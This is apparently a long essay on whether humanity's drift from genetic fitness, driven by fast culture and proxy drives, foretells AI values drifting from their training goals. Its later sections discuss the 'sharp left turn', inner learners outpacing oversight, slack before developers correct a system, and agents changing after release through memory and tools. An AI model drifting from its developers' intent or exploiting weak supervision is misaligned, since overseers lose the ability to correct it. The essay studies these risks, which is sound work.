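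Suppose a genetic variant makes people impatient, and in one generation impatient people marry young and have more children, so the variant becomes more common. A generation later, most people put off marriage until they have finished their studies, and impatience now leads to short relationships and fewer children. The earlier selection has not raised births under the new conditions, and may have lowered them.

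If heritability is 0.04 instead of 0.2, the illustration gives a rise of about 0.04 children per generation, and fertility takes about 12 generations, or 350 years, to go from 1.6 to 2.1. This is probably too pessimistic, since the DNA method misses rare variants and conditions may not change so much every generation. But heritability estimates from within one generation, such as those from twin studies, can greatly overstate how much of the response will last. Collins and Page acknowledge that the relevant genes may differ between countries, but they think different genes might still act through similar traits, such as a stronger wish for children.

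### No rebound so far

In *Fertility is going to go up* (January 2013), Collins argued that a recent rise in births in developed countries might be the start of a broad return to levels above replacement. Since then, births in the United States have fallen to a record low, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's data show no country with a clear, lasting recovery. In Collins and Page's model, countries that have completed their decline should already be gaining about 0.05 births per woman every five years. The world total would rise later, around 2060 according to Hanson's *How Long Will Population Fall?*, so it is too early to test that part of the forecast.

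A rise in yearly births per woman would not by itself prove that selection caused it. When many women postpone having children, the yearly figure falls, then recovers once they have them, even if nobody's final family size changes.

The lack of a rebound does not show that selection has stopped, either. The world average fell by about 1.1 births per woman between 1990 and 2026, or roughly 0.9 per generation. That is more than four times the rise in the illustration, so selection of that strength could have continued throughout without reversing the fall. To detect it, researchers would have to follow the same gene variants through several generations and check that they still had the same effect on family size.

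## Slow selection or indirect drives: which explains the drift

Given enough generations with reliable contraception, selection would probably produce people who want more children, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this would not fix the underlying problem. They argue that selection gave humans drives that served as proxies for spreading their genes, rather than the goal itself. Any large enough change in people's options would then stop those drives from reliably serving that goal. In this argument, the size of the change matters far more than its speed.

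The companion page to *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates the point with an imaginary medical treatment that replaces the DNA in all of a person's cells with other molecular machinery. The treatment makes the person immune to every illness and lengthens healthy life without altering their personality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled if their children received it, and that nearly everyone would accept it after some initial reluctance. These parents would have children and love them, but pass on no genes. They see similar evidence in present behaviour, since sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, while people compete hard for promotions and places at famous universities. A few people may really care about their genes, but Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some of them just enjoy winning, and would compete over DNA-free children instead.

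Nobody can check how parents would respond, but the forecast is plausible, and it separates the wish for children from a wish for genetic descendants. What happens next still depends on how quickly the treatment spreads. Only parents who refuse it pass on their genes, so selection would strongly favour any inherited reluctance. Suppose 1% of people have genes that make them always refuse, a tenth of everyone else accepts in each generation, and all families are the same size. Refusers would make up half of the people who still have DNA after about 44 generations, or 1,300 years. If the treatment reached everybody within one lifetime, no genes would be left for selection to act on.

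### Why selection settled for proxies

Yudkowsky had set out the diagnosis much earlier, in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). He describes a creature that wants only inclusive fitness. It would have sex only to reproduce, and it would stop eating fatty food once it learned that the food no longer helped. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she used up more than she contributed, and then end her life. Yudkowsky thinks such a creature is possible, but he gives two reasons why selection did not produce it.

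One reason selection produced indirect drives, rather than a desire for fitness itself, is that animals don't know enough to pursue fitness directly. People have understood natural selection for less than two centuries, and biologists worked out the subtler idea of inclusive fitness only recently. A creature that pursued fitness without knowing why returning favours increases it would do badly. Other animals are even less able to pursue fitness directly, because they can't work out that fat eaten in autumn will keep them alive through winter to mate in spring. Selection favoured brains that find fatty food rewarding in itself, so the animal only has to learn where to get it.

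The second reason is that selection had too little time. Human ancestors already had their drives when they began to reason about distant consequences, and a fairly small change was enough to direct the new ability towards getting food and sex. Selection would have had to rebuild the whole system of motivation to replace all those drives with a single wish for fitness. "Evolution can't refactor code that fast," Yudkowsky writes, using the programmers' term for reorganising a program. He speculates that another billion years of selection might do it.

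The proxy diagnosis therefore includes a claim about speed, but it compares selection with the arrival of reasoning, whereas the speed argument compares selection with culture. The diagnosis also doesn't depend on speed alone, because selection could not have given animals that couldn't reason a goal they were unable to use, however long it worked on them.

### Changing one cause at a time

To tell whether fast cultural change or proxy drives explain the drift, we have to change one without the other. Mowshowitz changes both in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He imagines a world in which civilisation took millions of years to develop and people consciously pursued genetic fitness, and argues that such a history would have to change our expectations about AI. This is a fair reason to count human history as evidence of something. But because his example removes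 both fast cultural change and proxy drives, it can't show which of them matters.

The moving-target model allows a rough comparison. Let *p* be the share of each shift in the best behaviour that people make up within their own lives. The steady lag is then

*L* = (1 − *p*) × *k* × *V*s / *V*A

People with an explicit wish for fitness would notice that conditions had changed and adjust, so their *p* would be close to 1. People with proxy drives adjust only where the drives reward it, and their *p* is set to 0 for simplicity. The table uses the earlier values of *V*A = 0.5 and *V*s = 20, with a *k* of 0.001 for slow culture, a *k* of 0.1 for fast culture, and a *p* of 0.99 for the explicit wish. All of these values are invented. Lags are in standard deviations.

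| | Proxy drives | Explicit wish for fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow culture | Departures appear, but selection keeps them small (lag 0.04) | Hardly any departure (lag 0.0004) |
| Fast culture | Large departures appear and last (lag 4) | Mistakes appear, but people soon correct them (lag 0.04) |

The first case is slow culture with proxy drives. Suppose contraception had improved gradually over 100,000 years, from herbs that occasionally worked to a pill that nearly always does. In every generation, people who disliked the herbs, or who wanted children for their own sake, would have left slightly more descendants. By the time the pill arrived, most people would probably have wanted children so much that the pill made little difference. They would still have been acting on a proxy, because wanting children is different from wanting to spread genes, and they might have accepted DNA-free children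 as readily as anyone today. Selection corrects a proxy after it stops leading people to spread their genes, but the correction doesn't prevent the next failure.

Even in a fast-changing culture, someone who explicitly wanted genetic descendants above all would avoid the pill and see a sperm bank as an opportunity. They might still, through ignorance, have two children and educate them expensively in the belief that this would bring more grandchildren. They could correct that mistake once they learned of the Swedish study that found otherwise. This would take perhaps a few decades and require no genetic change.

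This result assumes that the wish stays the same. If people learned it from their parents, it could spread or disappear like any other learned value, and fast cultural change might replace it within a few generations. The lag stays small only if the wish is inborn or people deliberately protect it.

If culture changed slowly and people also had an explicit wish for descendants, even mistakes would be rare, since what grandparents had learned about raising a family would still hold. Humans actually have proxy drives and a fast-changing culture, and in that case selection can close the gap only if the change slows down or stops.

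The formula multiplies speed by indirectness, so the lag is zero if either is zero. In this model, a lasting departure from fitness needs both, although proxies and a change in options are enough to start one. So Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right about why humans could drift from fitness, while speed explains why the drift became large and why selection has not undone it.

Slow selection and indirect drives are not enough to cause drift, even together. The change must also break the link between a drive and fitness, which farming apparently did not do. Outside the model, fast change isn't always necessary either, because a mismatch can persist when no workable improvement arises for selection to favour, as with the enzyme RuBisCO.

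Some evidence could overturn this division between the causes. If birth rates stayed low for 50 generations in steady conditions while the wish for children remained heritable, slow selection would be a poor explanation, and the proxies would have to account for the drift by themselves. If well-informed people who sincerely wanted as many descendants as possible still had small families, something other than proxies would be at work. The first test would take over a thousand years. The second is easier in principle, but people who want large families usually have religious or personal reasons, and few would say they wanted to spread their genes.

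### A designer who comes back after 100,000 years

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes approaches the question through a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to do about as well as possible at passing on genes. She gives them a brain that learns throughout life and a set of drives to guide that learning. For example, pain teaches them to avoid injury, and sweet food brings pleasure when they are hungry. She tests the design in the Africa of that time, makes some adjustments and leaves.

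When she returns in 2025, some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the details of their tattoos. Others take a drug to reduce the appetite she gave them, because they dislike it, or take hormones to prevent pregnancy. She had given people a taste for novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, but it now also leads them to explore imaginary landscapes in video games at home. The people in her tests didn't want fitness for its own sake either, because they had no concept of it. Byrnes argues that this made little difference then but mattered far more once people could reshape their world.

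Ev has designed many other species and always checks on them after 5,000 generations. When their behaviour surprises her, the cause is usually external, such as a colder climate or a new competitor. Occasionally the animals have changed their own surroundings, as burrowing animals gradually alter the soil. Humans have changed theirs faster and more drastically than any other species, and they are still doing so. Byrnes is confident that Ev would be even more shocked after another 100,000 years.

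He also thinks culture often moves towards stronger rewards over time. Ice cream, video games and social media, for example, satisfy old drives more intensely than anything before them, though individuals can refuse such things (Byrnes says he has no wish to take cocaine). This trend can push *p* in the formula below zero, because people use what they learn to satisfy their drives in ways that take them further from fitness. With *p* at −0.5, the lag under fast culture would be 6 instead of 4.

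The story is less useful on speed. Byrnes assumes that genes hardly change in 5,000 generations, which is doubtful as history. This assumption also removes selection's correction of the drives, which the speed argument is about, so changes add up. Even at the slow rate in the table, 0.001 standard deviations per generation, the drives would be 5 standard deviations from their best values after 5,000 generations, compared with only 0.04 if selection were at work. Slow culture in Ev's world eventually does as much damage as fast culture, so the story can't show that culture has to outpace selection to do damage. It does show how people with fixed drives can transform their surroundings until those drives lead to behaviour that nobody foresaw.

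Surprise is also a less exact measure than fitness. A tattoo might surprise Ev without reducing the number of children its owner has. Whether she would welcome people who had replaced their DNA depends on what she originally wanted, and Byrnes points out that readers can make that up.

Speed would matter again if Ev returned every thousand years to reset the drives. She would have had about twelve chances since farming began, and quite possibly none since the pill went on sale. More frequent visits would reduce the lag, but if she ever gave people a lasting wish for fitness itself, she could largely stop visiting.

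### An old system or a fresh one

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the way these arguments compare ancient people with modern ones. AI researchers worry about a system that learns in one environment and then behaves differently when its developers use it in another. Pope says that humans are not an example of this, because nobody trained a person in prehistoric Africa and then released them into a modern city. Every person starts as a baby and keeps learning for life from rewards and wrong predictions. Ancient and modern people are therefore separate "training runs", in which much the same system learned from different data, so we should expect them to behave differently.

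Pope is right about learned values. A child born today learns from today's world, so its learned values do not have to catch up. But the rewards that guide its learning come from drives that selection shaped long ago, and the speed argument concerns those drives. Pope's objection therefore limits the lag to the drives but does not remove it.

Some changes also happen before a new generation grows up. A woman who was 35 when the pill went on sale in 1960 had formed most of her values without it. She can reasonably be described as a trained system in a new setting, though Pope would add that she was still learning.

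Mowshowitz would not be reassured even if Pope were right. He argues that if each generation is a fresh system, its values depend heavily on the data it learns from, the conditions in which it learns and the abilities it has at the time. AI developers will keep changing all of these as they build more capable systems. In a comment on Mowshowitz's reply, Pope called this view baffling and asked where else a system's values could come from. He holds that developers influence a system's values through the training they choose.

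Both writers thus treat whatever a system learns from as the immediate source of its values. In humans, this gives speed a second role, because schools, films and housing prices affect what each generation comes to care about and can change greatly in 30 years without any change in the genes. Few people choose these influences for their effect on the number of descendants. Values can therefore change between generations as fast as the conditions of childhood do, and selection would lag behind even if it were ten times faster.

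### Whether there is much drift to explain

Other writers in the AI debate deny that humans have departed far from what selection favoured. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, objects to the premise that selection optimised humans for fitness. He imagines a breeder who lets pale moths reproduce more than dark ones, so that each copy of the pale gene variant leaves 45 copies in the next generation and each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. These fitness figures measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths, but the breeder is selecting only for paleness. Sotala thinks natural selection likewise favours particular traits, and different ones at different times. Dark moths did better in sooty English cities, and pale ones recovered when the air became cleaner. He therefore asks whether people still have the desires that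 selection favoured, and finds that they mostly do.

One reader replied that birds eat the moths they can see, so survival and reproduction, not chance, determine which colour spreads. That seems a good reason to keep treating fitness as the standard, even if no animal pursues it.

Sotala also doubts that contraception broke a previously reliable link between sex and surviving children. Babies need years of care, so lust alone was never enough to produce children who survived, and people could always limit their families by neglect or infanticide. He cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, which found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers generally have fewer children than farmers, who can put theirs to work. He suggests that people inherited a flexible way of weighing children against other desires, which may now lead to small families much as it did among foragers.

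If Sotala is right, small families are an old response, and human desires need not have changed. But the speed argument requires only that the response now serves fitness badly, as the Swedish records suggest. In a reply to a reader, Sotala accepts that old behaviour can have very different consequences in a new context, but he rejects the stronger claim that people now act in ways completely divorced from what selection favoured.

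In *Evolution Solved Alignment*, Jacob Cannell (2023) points to the size of the human population, which he puts at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. He also argues that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we should expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations that had died out this way. The absence of ruins is weak evidence, because very few species may ever have come close to building a civilisation. Population growth isn't evidence that human drives kept up with cultural change either, since it reflects absolute rather than relative fitness. Readers of his essay added that a gene can spread by giving its carriers an advantage over others even while it reduces the fertility of the whole species.

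Cannell's second argument is that selection can correct the drift. Some people consciously try to have many descendants, and he expects the genes behind this behaviour to become more common if the other drives fail too often. This is consistent with the speed argument, which is only that such a correction comes late. One reader agreed that a few handfuls of generations might be enough to shift a population, but doubted that evolutionary timescales are the ones that matter today. Cannell's argument works only if culture changes slowly enough for selection to catch up, and so far it has changed too fast.

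Katja Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, uses a broader standard, in which natural selection favours anything that tends to exist, including tools, ideas and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. Humanity may be doing "astonishingly well" by this standard, because it might last a very long time and spread to other galaxies. If people one day settled the galaxy with DNA-free children, Grace could count that as a success even though the settlers' inclusive fitness would be zero. Critics replied that selection does not reliably promote lasting existence, because it can favour individuals whose traits drive their own group to extinction. The speed argument could also hold even if humanity meets Grace's standard, because a species can survive for a very long time while its members' drives lag behind their surroundings.

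## Whether AI training contains the same gap

Pope's point that each person is a fresh system is part of a larger argument about speed. He accepts that human abilities took something like a sharp left turn, which he attributes to culture. Brains learn far faster than selection does, but before culture, what an animal learned was lost when it died. Culture let people keep some of that learning, and progress sped up enormously. Pope argues that AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, so AI won't make a similar jump. He also thinks human values diverged from fitness because selection produced a fast learner and then didn't guide what it learned.

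### Pope's calculation

Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second to what it has learned, and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 631 million seconds. One person's brain would then make about 1.26 billion updates per generation. Natural selection takes one step in that time, when the next generation inherits a slightly different mix of genes.

Some of the 1.26 billion updates can outlast the animal only if its species has culture. Pope supposes that one part in 10,000 becomes shared knowledge, which leaves about 126,000 lasting updates for each step of selection. His figure of 100,000 comes from this calculation.

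On this account, brains improved gradually for a very long time with little visible result, then achieved far more once each generation could start from what the last had learned. The jump did not require a sudden improvement in brains. One reader of Pope's essay replied that this might explain the beginnings of culture but not the second acceleration, which came long afterwards, once enough people with modern minds were in contact. By then, each generation had been passing on what it learned for thousands of years.

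### What a brain update is worth

Pope's ratio compares numbers of steps, so it is a ratio of speeds only if one brain update achieves about as much as one generation of selection. Pope thinks an update probably achieves more, because the brain learns by a better method, but he doesn't measure how much either achieves.

Both can be estimated in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one thing from about a million. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) summarises how Thomas Landauer estimated how fast people store information. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and took tests minutes or days later. In many experiments, a second group took the test without having seen or heard the material, which showed how much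 people could guess. People retained about two bits per second whatever the material. At Pope's two updates a second, that is about one bit per update, though Landauer trusted his estimate only to within a factor of ten.

World-record holders in memory contests do somewhat better. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate that these record holders take in about 5 bits per second when memorising binary digits and 18 when memorising a pack of cards, or 2.5 to 9 bits per update. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that their broader claim, that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, is contested.

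Most updates probably store much less. Zheng and Meister discuss an experiment in which raising kittens among vertical stripes changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw lines within about 20 degrees of vertical instead of at every angle. Learning that difference perfectly takes only about two bits, and a day contains more than 170,000 of Pope's updates.

Estimates for selection vary much more. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a simple case. If two parents have 16 children and only two of them reproduce, selection has kept one child in eight, which is three bits' worth of choice. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit of this form, which he first published in 1995. If a couple has *N* offspring on average, selection can add at most about

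log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation

to the information that a species' genes express in its bodies and behaviour. With four children per couple, the limit is one bit for all traits together, so the brain's share is smaller still. Actual rates may be far below the limit. In Worden's example, a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. It has to evolve in about ten stages, each of which takes some 130 generations to spread, so the rate is 0.03 bits per generation.

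The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, as Worden describes it, a genome has *G* positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. Sexual reproduction keeps mixing the genomes, so children still differ by about √*G* in fitness, and removing the worse half raises the average by a similar amount. Worden takes *G* to be about 100 million for humans, which gives 10,000 bits per generation. He rejects the model because the effects of real genes don't simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme is missing, however good the others are.

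A more recent analysis, by Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, lies between these two. They measure how far selection shifts the likely outcome of evolution away from what mutation and chance would produce. They prove a limit that can exceed the early limits by a factor as large as the population, provided selection on each gene is weak. In their human example, with an effective population of 10,000, the limit is 600 bits per generation. They think selection is unlikely ever to have sustained this rate, because some of it was strong and therefore inefficient, and some later reversed.

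If Pope's 126,000 lasting updates hold one bit each, culture's lead over selection depends on which estimate is right:

| Bits that selection adds per generation | Culture's lead |
|---|---|
| 0.03 (Worden's example) | about 4 million times |
| 1 (Worden's limit with four children per couple) | about 126,000 times |
| 600 (Hledík and colleagues' example) | about 210 times |
| 10,000 (MacKay's model, with Worden's *G*) | about 13 times |

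So Pope's premise is about right if Landauer and Worden are right. But Worden concedes that his 1995 argument was not a rigorous proof, and Hledík and colleagues attribute such strict early limits to models that left out chance. Their own limit is highest for traits that depend on many genes with weak effects, which probably include human drives. A lead of a few hundred times therefore seems as defensible as one of 100,000 times. It is also closer to the ratios of roughly 35 to 300 that Perreault obtained from artefacts and from the spread of humans, although those ratios measure different things.

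The share that culture keeps is even less certain. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an English speaker has learned 12.5 million bits of language by adulthood, mostly the meanings of words. That is about 1% of 1.26 billion, or a hundred times the share Pope allows for everything culture keeps. But nearly all those words existed before the speaker was born, so the estimate shows how much one generation can pass to the next, while Pope's calculation depends on how much each generation adds.

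Counting bits also doesn't measure what the information is for. The remembered order of a pack of cards may contain as many bits as a better eye. We therefore can't use culture's lead in bits to work out *k*, the speed at which the best strength of a drive changes, which the argument about values requires.

### Three conditions for a repeat

Pope concludes that an AI developer could reproduce the human jump, by the same mechanism, only by doing three things:

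- deliberately build an obvious inner learner whose own training goal includes nothing about human values
- give this learner billions of times as much optimising power as the process that shapes it
- let it run without supervision, limits or intervention

He compares this to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps. He thinks even a developer who cared only about abilities would be foolish to create such a huge imbalance of power, because it wastes computing. Researchers using Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method that trains a system to pick up new tasks quickly, have tried giving the inner loop 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer one. Others then removed almost all of the inner loop's computing and got about the same performance. Developers do better putting most of their computing into one large training run than dividing it among millions of small ones and discarding the results.

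Pope admits that developers usually train each new model from scratch, but he thinks this loses little, because each leading model uses several times as much computing as the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only a ninth as much as the newest. In humans, each generation's brains do about as much learning as those of the generation before. Five hundred generations of ancestors therefore did about 500 times as much learning as the present one, so there was far more to gain by preserving what they learned.

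Some developers now also keep part of what an earlier model learned. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that started with the compatible part of its predecessor's weights and then trained on about 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Pope's "from scratch" therefore no longer holds for every model, but this example supports his main point, because learning that developers already carry over can't cause a sudden jump later.

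One reader suggested that AI might still have untapped learning. Models have been trained on much of the internet, and one that came to understand science well enough to tell good material from bad might suddenly learn more from all of it. Another reader replied that the benefit would arrive gradually if developers already used models to filter training data. Pope accepts that progress could become very fast if AIs contributed to AI research or refined their own training data, but he regards these as different mechanisms, with less untapped learning to release.

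### Three ways to match evolution with AI

Whether AI has a gap like the human one depends on what in AI corresponds to selection and what to a lifetime. The table gives three possibilities. Its counts of weight updates come from two smaller models because the leading companies generally don't publish theirs.

| In place of selection | In place of a lifetime | Rough pace | Is there a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
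| Gradient descent | The model's use after release | A weight update every few seconds during training, then none until the developers train again | Hardly any during training; one opens at release, but most of what the model then learns disappears with the conversation |
| Developers' design choices | A training run | About 24,000 to 156,000 weight updates for each design | Yes, but developers can watch and stop the run, and they keep the weights |
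| The release of new models | The time between releases, with memory, shared data and teams of agents as culture | Perhaps six months, or 1.6 billion tokens for one copy running all the time | Yes, where lessons last and nobody checks them |

Yudkowsky and Soares usually treat gradient descent as the counterpart of selection. *OpenWAM* (2026) reports 155,862 updates in about seven days for a model that learns to control robots, or about one update every four seconds. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes a small language model that trained on 50 billion tokens in about 24,000 updates, each using 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Between updates, the model could pick up only what a single sequence contained, which is far less than 1.26 billion steps of learning.

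The order of events also differs. Selection acted after every generation, whereas gradient descent finishes before deployment, when the model starts learning from its context. In Solar Open 2, that context can hold a million tokens.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* favours comparing the human genome with a developer's program code, and a person's lifetime of learning with a training run. In this comparison, Byrnes writes, evolution corresponds at most to an automated search over a few settings. Each design then gets 8,000 to 53,000 times fewer steps than Pope's figure for a human generation. But a weight update does much more than Pope's brain update. In the small language model, each update is averaged over 2.1 million tokens, which would take a person more than 100 hours to read. If we count tokens instead of weight updates, the small model's total is 40 times the number of updates a brain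 makes in 20 years, and Solar Open 2's is about 9,500 times that number.

The size of this gap therefore depends on the unit, but the human jump depended on more than the size of the gap. When a training run ends, the developers still have the weights and can use what they observed to choose the next design. Natural selection could not plan ahead like this. However often developers update the model towards the training goal, that goal can still be a poor proxy for what they want.

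The comparison with releases comes closest to human culture. If a developer releases a new model every six months and one copy of the current model runs continuously at 100 tokens a second, that copy produces about 1.6 billion tokens before the next release, slightly more than the number of updates in Pope's human generation. If one token in 10,000 ended up in lasting notes, as in his assumption about culture, the notes would contain about 160,000 tokens and fit easily into Solar Open 2's context. Thousands of copies could share the same notes.

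These speeds and intervals are illustrative, and producing a token is not the same as learning something. Still, the calculation shows that the necessary imbalance can arise without anyone intending it. Developers can inspect or erase a memory at any time, so the imbalance need not last until the next release. The relevant interval is then the time between these checks, and only experiments on deployed agents can show how much changes in that time.

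### Whether death was really the bottleneck

Pope's conclusion holds only if we understand why culture took off, and the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit replied in 2023 that we don't. Many animals pass on more than genes to their offspring. Parents teach by example, mothers send hormonal signals before birth, and beavers leave dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another perform it. Kulveit considers this a channel through which young animals could copy much of their parents' behaviour. If monkeys had such a channel, and keeping what parents had learned was as valuable as Pope says, it is strange that they gained so little from it.

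One reader objected that these channels are far weaker than speech. A young beaver inherits the dam but not a better way to build dams, and an animal that imitates an action doesn't learn why it works. The reader proposed changing Pope's claim to say that other animals can't improve on what they inherit from one generation to the next. The change is reasonable, but it makes death a less important bottleneck than the ability to build on earlier ideas. More capacity for passing on information doesn't necessarily provide that ability.

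Kulveit suggests that culture began a second evolutionary process, in which ideas competed and spread through human brains. An idea could spread widely once each person who held it passed it to more than one other on average, much as a value that lowers fitness spreads in the models of cultural transmission. He illustrates this with an imaginary spell that raises an ancestor's fitness by half when they recite exactly the right 128 bits. People might have been able to memorise and repeat 128 bits long before anyone found the right ones, and the change would then have been sudden.

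The evidence for deciding between these histories is poor. Genes and culture have shaped each other for perhaps 10,000 generations, so the traits that distinguish people today, such as children's exceptional ability to absorb knowledge, may be results of culture rather than its causes. Kulveit compares mistaking such results for causes to inferring from modern chihuahuas that their wolf ancestors had an untapped capacity for harmlessness. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* adds that researchers don't agree on whether symbolic language, accurate imitation or new social structures made the difference.

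Kulveit also thinks AI still wastes learning. When a user explained something new to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, the model no longer knew it in the next conversation. This closely resembles how an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Pope's argument about computing covers what a model learns in training, but not what it works out for users afterwards. Nobody knows how much of that would be worth keeping, and memory that lasts between conversations already keeps some of it.

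Human history is one case, and with its mechanism in dispute it can neither predict a jump in AI nor rule one out.

### How large the gap has to be

Mowshowitz accepts much of Pope's account of culture but thinks the three conditions are too strict. He argues that a system behaves the same way whether or not its developers built the inner learner deliberately, and that its goal is unlikely to match human values exactly, even if the developers try to mention them in it. He finds the factor of billions arbitrary, since the inner learner only has to be better at the things that matter. Supervision only has to be too weak, not absent, just as reproductive fitness has been too weak to restrain modern culture.

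The moving-target model supports Mowshowitz on the size of the gap, since its population fell far behind a best value that moved only a few times faster than the sustainable limit. Values fall behind only if change is faster than correction, but a small excess is enough if it lasts.

But Pope's large numbers do matter to the separate claim that abilities will leap suddenly. Progress can jump by a huge factor when a civilisation that has been discarding nearly all of its learning suddenly begins to keep it, whereas one that already keeps most of its learning has little left to gain. Pope therefore has a decent argument against a repeat of the human leap in abilities, but it gives little reason to think that AI values won't drift between corrections.

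*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses "slack" to mean how far an inner learner can drift before the outer process corrects it. Slack depends on how often the correction comes and what it can detect. A system has little slack if people rate its every answer, and a lot if it chooses its own training data. One reader doubted that measuring slack would end the dispute. The reader expected that evidence of a lot of slack would change minds on Pope's side, but that Yudkowsky and Soares would still worry if there were little, because they doubt that people can or will use the chance to intervene well.

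### AIs that build on their own ideas

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training for us to draw detailed lessons from it. But he thinks Pope explains how people share ideas, which language models can also do, and not how people select good ideas and build on them. If we locked a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they would come out knowing more mathematics, without having received any new data. An AI that could do this in any field would keep creating new options for itself, and values that suited its old options might not suit the new ones.

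Byrnes distinguishes two ways of selecting ideas. One is to test them against outside evidence. When the AI system AlphaZero taught itself chess, the rules determined who won each game, and a program such as Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof. The other is discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what one already knows. People built most of mathematics without proof-checking programs, and nothing comparable to Lean exists for law, military strategy or running a business.

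Pope expects an AI to need new experiments before it can move far beyond existing knowledge. If so, developers could watch for a gap opening by counting the AI's experiments. Byrnes replies that evidence is only an input, and that discernment drives and directs what an AI learns from it. An AI with good discernment could learn a great deal from published papers that people have analysed badly, and developers who only counted its experiments would miss this.

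In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available models did not have the full combination of generation, selection and accumulation "to any significant degree". He thought they had some discernment but could not use it to build up lasting knowledge. He added that no AI had yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, though he joked that this might already be out of date.

The remark about conjectures is now out of date. By late 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and computers had checked the proofs. In mathematics, at least, AIs can generate new ideas and identify the good ones, and later systems can build on checked proofs as mathematicians build on published ones. It is now hard to say that AIs lack the combination to any significant degree.

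His broader claim has held up better, because mathematics is the field where he expected outside checking to make up for missing discernment. AI agents also do a growing share of AI research, but experiments can settle many of the questions there. Success in these two fields doesn't show that an AI could make a month's unaided progress in law or moral philosophy.

Accumulation also still depends heavily on developers. Solar Open 2 inherited knowledge from its predecessor because its developers transplanted the weights, not because the earlier model had revised them. But notes and shared libraries can accumulate without any change to the weights, and human science relies on written records in much the same way. Byrnes thought context was far more limited than weight updates, but a million tokens can hold several long books, and an agent can replace the contents of its context as it works.

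Byrnes separates this kind of learning from the improvements developers make by adding data or enlarging a model. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without outside help, using much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. He compares AIs designing better AIs, a different process, to early humans breeding cleverer descendants. He expected the change to full autonomous learning to take longer than a single training run, possibly a couple of years. The progress in mathematics fits a gradual change that reaches some fields before others.

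If so, the gap will open first where AIs can check their own ideas and people can't easily follow the results. Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, and Byrnes agrees that it would make a big difference if developers supervised AIs closely instead. He doubts that testing before release can replace this supervision, because an AI running a company, for example, would have to keep working out things that nobody could have predicted during testing.

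## Change after release: memory, context and tools

Developers test a system before they release it, but today's agents keep changing once people use them. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so it can act, see the result and act again. The software around the model, often called the harness, supplies its instructions, memory and tools, which can all change while the model's weights stay fixed.

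### What can change, and what companies use

*DriftGuard* (2026) describes persistent memory as a standard part of commercial agents. For example, coding assistants keep notes on a codebase, and personal assistants keep a record of what their users like.

Summaries of long contexts are also widely used commercially. A long task can exceed the context's maximum length. The software then has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Cursor among the popular coding agents that mostly work this way.

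Agents can also acquire new tools, which are programs they call to do things like search a database or send an email. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 6,062 tools on 288 servers that offer them to agents through a common standard. Some agents also rewrite their own instructions, write their own tools or imitate other agents. The experiments on these abilities use research systems, so they don't establish how much companies rely on agents with these abilities.

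Finally, developers can update the weights, as they do when they release a new version. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* that retraining after every session is prohibitively expensive, and that training on a few recent interactions tends to erode a model's general abilities.

An agent's behaviour can change after release without a change in its values. The agent may have lost an instruction, in which case restoring it should largely fix the problem. It may have lost a skill, so that it fails at something it is still trying to do. Or it may still have both but now choose differently, and only this last case resembles a change in values.

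### A model of drift and correction

Suppose an agent's behaviour moves away from what its developers intended by an amount *d* each day. They check it every *T* days, and each check removes a share *q* of the deviation. If the deviation just before a check is *x*, it is (1 − *q*)*x* just afterwards and grows by *Td* before the next one. It settles when these two add up to *x* again:

(1 − *q*)*x* + *Td* = *x*, so *x* = *Td*/*q*

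If a check every 30 days removes half of the deviation, *x* is 60*d*. An agent that starts with no deviation reaches 30*d* before the first check, 45*d* before the second and 52.5*d* before the third, then gradually approaches 60*d*. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real agent.

The moving-target model of selection has the same form, with *k* in place of *d*, one check per generation and *q* equal to *V*A/*V*s.

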